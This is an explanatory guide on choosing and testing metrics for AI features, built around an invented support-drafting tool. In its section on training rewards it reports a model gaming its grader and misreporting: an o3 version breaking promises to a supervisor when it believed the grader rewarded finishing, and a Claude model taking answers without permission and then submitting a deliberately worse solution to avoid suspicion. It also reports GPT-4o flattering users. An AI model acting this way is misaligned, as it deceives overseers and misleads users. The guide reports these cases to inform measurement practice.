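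Neither a rise nor a fall in queries per session is always good. The metric can fall because people abandon the search, so Kohavi and colleagues would aim to reduce it only if users complete their task. Cases closed without a human should likewise count as successes only if users complete their task. Sessions per user became a key part of how Bing judges experiments, but this relies on the researchers' assumption that a better experience eventually brings in more users, which controlled experiments of this kind cannot measure.

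A team can guard against this mistake by writing down why a number should rise or fall, and what would make that same change a bad sign. For the invented tool, the note might read: "Editing time should fall because the drafts need fewer corrections. If errors in sent replies rise at the same time, the fall is bad because agents are checking less."

### From code written to software used

The best evidence on how much of an early gain carries through to the final result comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, by combining public records of their work with Microsoft's data on which AI tools they used.

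The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Current non-users would have been a poor comparison group because many of them may use AI privately. They measured each developer's output relative to the weeks before adoption. The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that complete code as the developer types and for agents that write code while the developer supervises.

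| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | +10% | +20% |

In the headline result, commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Each figure is a sum of separate effects, and the two don't cover the same set of tools. The 180% includes 34 percentage points from unsupervised agents, which cannot publish releases themselves and so add nothing to the 30%. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, which is still far more than the 30% for releases.

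The explanation the researchers favour is that people remain the bottleneck at later stages. In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage grows by

*G* = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on the material it receives, and *σ* measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which give *ρ* = −3. For the 228% rise in lines of code (*A* = 3.28), the formula predicts 54% more files changed, and the measured figure was 51%. The researchers chose the values to match these data, so this comparison is a check on the fit. As *A* grows without limit, *G* approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so even infinitely fast code-writing would raise output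 at the next stage by only 59%.

The last link, from released software to people using it, looks weaker still. In 2023 and 2024, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps were released each month, and in April 2026 about 100,000 were. But each month's new apps collected roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months as before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't rise either. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people have no more attention to give.

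The study is observational, so adopters may differ from the people they were compared with. For instance, developers might take up a new tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers checked this with Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting rise in commits of only 23%, compared with 109% for supervised agents. The release figures are less reliable. They exclude most developers, because most had published no release in the weeks before adoption. They also vary by tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex, though the two groups may have differed to begin with.

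The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, and the app-store figures cover little more than a year of coding-agent use. Release counts don't measure benefit directly either, since one release may contain twice as many improvements as the last, and the study could measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. The study shows convincingly that commits are a poor guide to releases, but not that the extra code was worthless.

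In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026), Demirer advises companies to move resources to the bottlenecks at the end of the process. One firm that doubled its code output had to find people to review it (see the section on displaced behaviour). For measurement, this means following the work at least one stage further than the tool does. Ju and Aral (2025) did this with advertisements in *Collaborating with AI Agents*. Teams of one person and one AI produced 50% more ads per worker than teams of two people. The researchers then had independent people rate the ads and ran them on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times.

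### Testing a proxy on past launches

A team that has to use a proxy can test it. In measurement research, construct validity means that an instrument captures what it claims to capture. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the kinds of evidence for it, which translate into questions about the invented tool's solved rate:

- Content: does the metric cover the whole outcome? It misses customers who write again on day nine.
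- Criterion: does it agree with an outside standard? The team could phone 200 customers a month later and ask whether the problem is gone.
- Convergent and discriminant: does it move with related measures, and stay still when unrelated ones move? It should follow complaints about wrong answers, but not the length of replies.

*Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers who use language models as measuring instruments validate them unevenly, mostly by checking agreement with a related measure. Such agreement is weak evidence if both measures share a fault. For example, a model and a hurried human rater may agree closely because both give long replies higher scores.

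The most direct test uses past launches. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses a company's logged experiments to choose a proxy. For each launch, the team records how the proxy and the outcome moved and how certain each figure is. It can then count three kinds of error, as *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) proposes. The proxy may move when the outcome doesn't (type I), stay still when the outcome moves (type II), or move in the opposite direction (type III). Type III errors do the most damage, because the team releases a harmful change believing that it helped.

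Suppose the invented company has made ten earlier changes to its reply templates that clearly affected the solved rate, and the share of templates sent unedited moved in the same direction as the solved rate in eight of them. Coin flips would match the direction at least eight times out of ten about 5% of the time (56 in 1,024), so this evidence is encouraging but not strong. It is weaker if nine of the ten changes raised the solved rate, because a proxy that always went up would have matched nine.

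Correlations between the two measures can also come from noise. If an experiment's test group happens to have more enthusiastic users, both clicks and plays will be higher there even if the change has no effect. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* dealt with this at Netflix by splitting each experiment's users into two halves and comparing the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on plays in the other. The two effects were still correlated across 15 experiments with 50 test groups.

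Clicks were also much more sensitive, showing clear effects in about 60% of the groups, compared with 25% for plays. Teams like proxies for this sensitivity, but *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less it detects long-term movements in the north star. A larger experiment doesn't help. In the Netflix paper's simulations of changes with no effect on the north star, a team that relied on an imperfect proxy alone made more false discoveries as its experiments grew, because large experiments detect even tiny movements in the proxy.

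### Testing a proxy on a labelled sample

Most teams adding their first AI feature have no such history. They can take a sample of cases, find out what happened in each, and check whether the proxy would have predicted it. The hypothetical team does this with 1,000 tickets from a pilot in which the tool drafted every reply.

| Invented pilot | Draft sent unedited: solved | Draft edited first: solved |
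|---|---|---|
| Simple tickets | 400 of 500 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Complicated tickets | 50 of 100 (50%) | 165 of 300 (55%) |
| All tickets | 450 of 600 (75%) | 250 of 400 (62.5%) |

On both simple and complicated tickets, customers did better when an agent had edited the draft. Unedited drafts look better in the bottom row because agents mostly send them on simple tickets, which are easier to solve anyway. A team that pushed agents to edit less could lower the solved rate. This is why a proxy needs checking within subgroups such as ticket type, language and the agent's experience. These results don't prove that editing helps, since agents may choose which drafts to edit for other reasons, but they are enough to disqualify the proxy.

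A labelled sample can also correct a model grader. Landesberg and Narayan collect expensive, trustworthy labels for a small share of the answers, use them to estimate the label value that each grader score corresponds to, and apply that conversion to the rest. They tested this on 4,961 prompts answered by five versions of a chatbot. With labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time. Without the correction, the grader's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in none of 50 runs. However, the trustworthy labels came from GPT-5, so the test shows that a cheap grader can stand in for an expensive one, but not whether either agrees with customers.

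### Repeating the test when the model changes

A proxy that passed last year may fail with a new model. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) report a case at Meta in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*. They trained a classifier to read a chatbot's answers and predict whether the user would return within six hours, then compared its scores with the results of eight later experiments, which contained 113 comparisons between a new version and the existing one. The raw score gave 72 definite predictions about whether engagement would rise or fall. Of these, 24 were right and 31 were in the wrong direction.

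All 31 mistakes came from comparisons between models of different capability levels, where the raw score got only one of its 32 definite predictions right. A team that had tested the score only on small changes to one model would have seen no such mistakes and trusted it, then drawn the wrong conclusion when comparing that model with a much better or worse one.

The researchers also had a corrected score that accounted for the models' capability levels. They had fixed its formula before the eight experiments began, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the results. Of its 75 definite predictions, 58 were right and none pointed in the wrong direction. It was clearly better than the uncorrected score only when the models being compared had different capability levels. The score also predicts engagement, which is itself a proxy. People may return within six hours because the first answer was good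 or, like Bing's users, because it didn't work.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting a small new sample of labels for every new model, period or group of users. When they included a deliberately unhelpful version of the chatbot, this check showed that the old conversion greatly overstated its quality. Suppose the converted grader scores at the invented company predict that 80% of a new model's drafts are right, but experienced agents check 200 of them and find 144 (72%) right. A figure from a sample of this size typically varies by about 3 percentage points by chance, so a gap of 8 is too large to ignore. The team should work out a new conversion from fresh labels before it compares the new model with the old one.

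## Guarding against metrics that reward the wrong behaviour

A proxy can pass every test on past data and still fail once a team uses it as a target. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Most people know Goodhart's law by its later wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in the 1990s and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

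Some targets work well for years, so the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too strong. How badly a proxy fails depends on how it is connected to the outcome and how hard people optimise for it.

### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms: selection on noise, extreme values, changed causes and deliberate gaming.

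Selection on noise happens even when everybody is honest. Suppose a team scores many versions of its drafting tool. Each score is the version's true benefit plus a random error, and across versions the benefits and the errors both average zero and vary equally widely. The team picks a version that scores 2. Because benefit and error behave identically, each accounts on average for half of the score, so the expected true value is 1. In symbols, the score is *M* = *G* + *N*, where the true value *G* and the noise *N* are independent and have the same distribution. Given that *M* = 2, they have equal expected values, and these must add up to 2. If both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the general formula is

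E[*G* | *M*] = *M* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*N*)).

Noise with three times the variance of the true values would leave an expected benefit of only 0.5.

The team should still choose the version that scores 2, because a version that scores 1 has an expected value of 0.5. But the team should not promise the finance manager a benefit of 2. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, recommends choosing with one proxy and then estimating the benefit with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. The team can do this by testing the winning version again on new tickets.

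Occasional huge errors make the problem much worse. With normally distributed noise, high scorers are still better than average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the highest scorers. A team should therefore look for a bug before it trusts an unusually good result, such as Bing's 30% rise in revenue, which came from a bug.

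A proxy can also stop tracking the goal at extreme values. Height helps in basketball, but Garrabrant points out that the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk. For the invented support team, answering customers in two hours instead of two days is a real improvement, but answering in ten seconds means nobody has read the draft.

When something else causes both the proxy and the outcome, improving the proxy may not improve the outcome. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better. In the hypothetical pilot, unedited drafts and solved problems were linked because simple tickets produced both.

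Someone can game a metric only if they know what it is and have a different aim from the people who set it. In the usual story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras for the money. A support agent under pressure to raise the solved rate could record a repeat contact as a new problem. A larger experiment reduces noise but doesn't prevent this kind of misreporting.

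### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened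 its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI gave this account as an early assessment and didn't say how much of the shift came from the ratings.

The update's offline tests generally looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed this impression against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

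By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Accounts of the warning differ. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It also reports that the version won its A/B test because people came back more often. If the warning was vague, a sycophancy test would have helped, but if it was specific, the company already had the information and gave it too little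 weight.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch checks. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That change will help only if people who get bad answers eventually become dissatisfied.

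### Whether people prefer answers that serve them badly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Those whose AI endorsed what they had done became about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those whose AI didn't.

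In the other two experiments, participants imagined being a person in a dilemma whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Flattering replies reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they were 13% more inclined to come back. A team that chose between the two versions by ratings or return visits would have released the flattering one.

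The experiments measured intentions after a single exchange. They also had no neutral version, so the preference may partly reflect a dislike of being told off.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic AI, a challenging AI and a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without taking sides, all unlabelled. When asked which one they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They mostly chose it because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to, rather than for the quality of its advice. In a separate three-week study, people who talked to a sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point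 scale), though they spent just as much time with other people.

However, making a model more flattering than usual doesn't necessarily raise its ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of the same model: the ordinary version, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to flatter to different degrees. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

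In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing the models towards wrong answers. The accurate version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most flattering one 9%. Yet users rated the ordinary and most flattering versions similarly. The flattery did not measurably reduce the quality of the emails people wrote with the models' feedback.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people can dislike extra flattery. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They judged an ordinary AI more useful and more enjoyable than one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for the option a person was leaning towards than against it. Yet its advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together and improved accuracy in tasks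 with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the AI to push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter about as much as people like. This fits the other experiments, in which people rated candid replies lower but did not rate heavy flattery higher. If so, user ratings are most misleading when a team tries to make a model more candid, because the improvement will lower the ratings. This seems to have happened to OpenAI with GPT-5 in August 2025. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that the company cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%, and that many users found the changes jarring.

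Flattery does more harm in some tasks than in others. A person who asks an AI about a quarrel may need to hear the other side, and Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering AI mentioned it less often. Someone choosing an investment may get enough useful facts from a flattering answer to benefit overall.

### What return visits measure

Three months after withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It said that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

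Time spent is a poor measure of an assistant, so OpenAI is right to give it less weight. Return visits are more defensible, and Bing relies on sessions per user for the same reason. But people can return to a chatbot for reasons that rarely apply to a search engine. They may be lonely, have stopped trusting their own judgement, or enjoy hearing that they are right. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that a single change can make people both keener to return and worse at handling a conflict.

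OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* notes that this is a correlation and doesn't prove that use caused the harm. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, but even then, a high return rate would be a bad measure of how much good the product is doing.

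OpenAI also earns money when people come back. It has stated that its goals are aligned with its users' because people who get real help will want to subscribe long term. That is true of people who return because the product is useful, but people who have become dependent on it pay the same subscription.

Return visits are more informative when a team knows why people come back. Suppose the share of support agents who open the drafting tool every day rises from 60% to 80%. Some may be using it for new kinds of ticket, which is good news. Others may be asking for a third draft because the first two were useless, or may no longer feel able to write a two-line apology themselves. The usage log records all these visits in the same way. The team could separate repeated attempts at the same ticket from work on new tickets, and ask a sample of agents what they would have done without the tool. Tests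 of unassisted performance, which a later section covers, give better evidence of dependence than agents' own answers.

### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

In 2026, staff at several technology companies gamed a measure of their AI use. The measure was the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes and that companies usually pay for.

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the top token users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard went down two days after the press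 reported on it. Meta said the employee decided to take it down and the company had not asked for this.

The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* compares measuring employees by token consumption to judging a truck driver by how much fuel they burn. Engineers at other companies told Gergely, in *The Pulse*, how they inflated their AI use. One at Microsoft asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered, though this was ten times slower than reading it, and had the AI build prototypes of features they never meant to work on. The engineer did this only because they were afraid of appearing to use too little AI. At Salesforce, where engineers could look up each other's AI spending, many worked out the average and aimed slightly above it.

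Amazon's case is the most useful for a team that plans to collect such figures "for information only". *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes reports that employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in their performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching it anyway. The company had scrapped the leaderboard by June, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). In October it told engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and business results, according to *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

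These reports rely heavily on anonymous employees, so they can't show how much of the use was wasteful. Meta's leaderboard may also have achieved its aim, which one Meta engineer suspected was simply to increase AI use, partly because records of that use could help train Meta's next coding model. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, argued more generally that most people won't change how they work without an incentive.

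Shopify, which makes software for online shops, seems to have kept the benefit and avoided most of the waste. It had a token leaderboard in 2025 and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering talks to the people who spend the most about what they are building. If someone's spending suddenly jumps, an automatic limit cuts them off until they confirm that they meant it. This account comes from the head of engineering, but the idea is sound because talking to people about their work quickly exposes pointless use.

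### When the metric is also the training reward

People who game a metric have limited time and may feel embarrassed, but neither restrains reinforcement learning. If the metric also serves as the reward, training will reinforce whatever raises it, including habits that nobody thought to forbid. A drafting tool trained on whether agents accept its drafts may learn to write correct replies, or replies whose errors are hard to spot.

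A model can also learn about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that follows its developers' intentions and a model that seeks the grader's approval act identically, so a good score doesn't show which one the team has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that made them choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

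The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty in this task depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests, though more strongly in some than in others. OpenAI did not release these versions, and safety training might have changed the result. Still, the experiment is strong evidence of cause and effect, because the two copies differed only in the documents they had been given.

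In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left deliberate manipulation by the model out of its analysis because models were not capable enough. Models have since become capable of it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case, documented by Anthropic, in which its Claude Mythos model obtained a test's correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

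A product team should therefore never use the training reward as its evidence that training worked. It needs a separate measure, such as human checks on a set of tickets that the training process never sees. The price is that the team can't train on those labels, which hurts when labels are scarce. (Repeated retraining on users' reactions can also create a cycle, which the section on feedback loops covers.)

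### An acceptance target in the support team

Suppose the invented drafting tool has improved since the pilot, and 9,000 of its 10,000 weekly drafts are now correct. Agents send 80% of the correct drafts and 20% of the wrong ones. A manager decides that the company isn't getting its money's worth and tells agents to accept at least 90% of drafts, and they respond by reading the drafts less carefully.

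| Invented figures per week | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts sent | 7,200 of 9,000 (80%) | 8,550 of 9,000 (95%) |
| Wrong drafts sent | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Acceptance rate | 74% | 90.5% |
| Share of sent drafts that are wrong | 2.7% | 5.5% |

The acceptance rate has risen by 16.5 percentage points, but 300 more customers a week get a wrong answer. The overall rate obscures this because correct drafts outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

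The target also did some good. Agents now use 1,350 more correct drafts a week, which they had been throwing away. This saves 135 hours a week, at 6 minutes per draft. The saving disappears if sending a wrong draft takes up 27 more minutes of staff time than catching it would have, because 300 wrong drafts would then use up the same 135 hours. Wrong refund amounts take 54 minutes to put right, so 300 of those would more than cancel the saving.

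The company promised to switch the drafts off if the solved rate fell to 68%, but that criterion might not catch the problem. If half of the 300 extra customers write again within seven days, and nothing else changes, the solved rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, from 70% to 68.5%.

### Defences and what they cost

The company can pair the acceptance rate with a guardrail metric that gets worse when agents stop reading the drafts. For example, it could require that no more than 3% of sent drafts are wrong. The team was within this limit before the target and well over it afterwards. It is hard to find out which drafts were wrong, though. Complaints are easy to count, but they miss every error that the customer doesn't notice.

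A random audit finds those errors too. Each week, an experienced agent could check 400 sent drafts chosen at random. About 11 would have been wrong before the target and about 22 afterwards, a difference the team would usually notice within a week. At 5 minutes per draft, the audit takes 33 hours, or about a quarter of the time the target saved. Checking 100 drafts takes only 8 hours, but the team would expect about 3 errors before the target and 6 afterwards, and would need roughly a month to tell the difference. A computer should choose the drafts, since agents who choose their own will pick good ones.

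A qualitative veto lets an experienced tester stop a launch even when the numbers look good. This was OpenAI's main lesson from GPT-4o, and the veto is the only defence here that can catch a problem nobody thought to measure. It will also block or delay some good changes, because testers can dislike something just for being unfamiliar, as users did after the iGoogle redesign. A sensible compromise is for the veto to pause the launch for a fixed period, say a week, while the team turns the tester's unease into something it can check. If a tester finds the drafts "too eager", the team can count how many of them promise something the company hasn't approved. The team should also keep a record of vetoes, so that it can give less say to a tester who is nearly always wrong.

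Rotating metrics makes them harder to game. The invented company could audit refund amounts one month and promises or tone the next, without announcing the order. Garrabrant's post similarly suggests keeping proxies secret from the people they measure. The argument is plausible, but it comes from theory rather than a workplace trial. Rotation makes months hard to compare, so the company should keep its main success metric fixed and rotate only the audits. If the metrics themselves are secret, staff can't work towards them and may resent being judged by them, so it is fairer to publish everything the company might check and keep only the timing secret.

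The company should also avoid pushing any proxy to an extreme. It could treat an acceptance rate above 85% as a reason to check whether agents are still reading the drafts, instead of demanding 90%. Some of these checks will waste a few hours because the drafts have in fact improved.

The company's rule against judging individual agents by the solved rate should cover acceptance too. Amazon's experience suggests that promising not to use the figures in reviews isn't enough if managers can still see them, so the dashboard should show only team totals. However, managers will then take longer to notice an agent who never opens the tool or one who sends every draft unread. The audit can still find errors in the unread drafts, and a team leader can find out who isn't using the tool by asking people how they use the drafts.

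## Forecasting second-order effects before launch

A team can only audit for a problem that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but nobody had created a launch test for it. To make planning such checks routine, a team can hold a forecasting session, where it lists how people and data might change once the feature is familiar, then chooses which changes to watch for. Many of the forecasts will be wrong, but the team still has to guess early what will matter because it can measure some things only before launch, such as how well agents write replies without the tool.

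### A working session

A first session can be done in two hours with four to seven people. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) kept its workshops to that size because smaller groups produce a narrower range of ideas and larger ones leave people waiting to speak. At least one participant should be a future user of the feature.

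1. Write a sentence that assumes success, such as "Agents use a draft for most tickets, and most drafts are right." Otherwise the group will spend the session listing bugs.
2. List everyone affected, including people who never touch the feature.
3. Ask five questions about each group. People write their answers alone first, so that the most senior person doesn't set the direction.
4. Go through the answers again for day 1, day 100 and day 1,000.
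5. Choose up to ten effects and give each one an owner.

For the second step, Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* separates customers from "non-customer stakeholders", such as bystanders and future generations. The invented support tool affects agents, customers, the finance team that approves refunds, the engineers who learn about faults from tickets, and people who will apply for support jobs next year. The table gives one possible answer to each question.

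| Question | Group | Possible answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What will they stop doing? | Agents | Telling engineers about a fault that keeps coming up |
| What will they do more of? | Customers | Writing in about small things, because replies now come within the hour |
| What will they check less? | Team leaders | New agents' replies |
| What will they learn to exploit? | Customers | Phrases that make the tool offer a refund |
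| What data will flow back? | Engineers who retrain the tool | Replies that the tool drafted |

The dates matter because both habits and staff change. On day 1, agents may look up every refund amount, and by day 100 only the large ones. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, more than half of the agents on day 1,000 will have joined after the launch. These newer agents can't go back to looking up refund amounts because they never learned how.

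### Established methods

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends a pre-mortem, in which the team imagines that the project has already failed and each person explains why. This gives people permission to criticise a plan their boss likes. *The premortem* (Collins) summarises an experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. That is useful against overconfidence, but lower confidence doesn't show that the students had found the plan's real weaknesses. A pre-mortem can also miss the effects of a feature that does exactly what the team hoped.

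The futures wheel is better suited to those effects. Jerome Glenn invented it as a student in 1971, according to The Millennium Project's *Futures Wheel* (2024). In the version that Govers and colleagues adapted for their workshops, a group writes a change, such as "AI drafts are normal", in the middle of a page and asks what happens next. The group writes the answers in a ring around the change, then repeats the question for each answer until there are three rings. For the support tool, faster replies might lead to fewer new hires, and then to a shortage of experienced agents. That would weaken the weekly audit, which depends on them to spot wrong drafts.

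Under Glenn's rule, an effect goes on the wheel only if everyone finds it plausible. The Millennium Project's *The Futures Polygon* criticises the wheel for having no step that estimates likelihood. This omission matters most in the outer ring. If each of three links in a chain has a 50% chance of holding, the last effect has only a one-in-eight chance of happening, but it appears on the wheel as if it were as likely as the first.

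Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* offers a lighter routine, which a team repeats when it conceives a product, plans its roadmap and builds each feature. The team asks what the intended and unintended consequences are, which good ones to focus on, and which ones to mitigate. People write their answers silently, read each other's notes, then silently add more. They then sort the consequences into those they can act on, only influence, or only monitor. This method fits into a team's normal planning more easily than the others here, but its questions are so broad that a group can answer them without considering long-term effects.

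In harms modelling, teams complete template sentences about how a feature could cause harm. Microsoft has separate templates for intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. The first is the most useful for second-order effects, because teams use it to identify who could be harmed when people use the feature as planned. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* lists four areas of harm: injuries, denial of important services, infringement of human rights and erosion of democratic and social structures. A team that considers only these areas could easily overlook effects such as a support agent slowly forgetting the refund rules.

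All four methods rely on imagination, whereas a small pilot lets the team watch people use the feature. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that measuring AI's second-order effects requires tests of people using it in context. Ten agents could use the drafts for four weeks and write two lines in a diary after each shift about anything they did differently. Before the pilot, the team can ask them which tasks they would teach a new colleague first, a question from Google PAIR's worksheet. The answers suggest which skills the company most needs to keep. The team can use a four-week pilot to correct the forecasts for day 1 and a few of those for day 100, but will learn little from it about day 1,000.

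### Language models that suggest harms

Language models are good at adding to a list of affected groups and possible risks. In *ECHO* (2025), a model was prompted to identify who would be affected by a system for screening job candidates, and its output included labour unions and other companies in the industry as well as the applicants. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that lists risks using the documentation of similar models and a database of past incidents.

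In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested a tool of the same name that suggests uses, affected people and harms while someone writes instructions for a model. Their 42 participants, recruited at Google, listed the harms of one feature unaided, practised with an aid, then listed the harms of a similar feature unaided. Participants who practised with the two versions of Farsight listed, on average, 2.4 and 3.0 more harms the second time. Those who practised with a written guide, based partly on Microsoft's harms modelling, listed 0.1 fewer. The extra harms were about as likely and severe as the earlier ones.

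The evidence for teams is weaker. Govers and colleagues report that teams with an AI assistant produced 48% more ideas about a companion chatbot than teams without one. But only 16 of the 79 extra ideas were risks; the rest were benefits and mitigations. The comparison also included only three teams with the assistant and three without, so one talkative team could account for much of the difference. For a system that allocates kidneys, teams with the assistant listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42.

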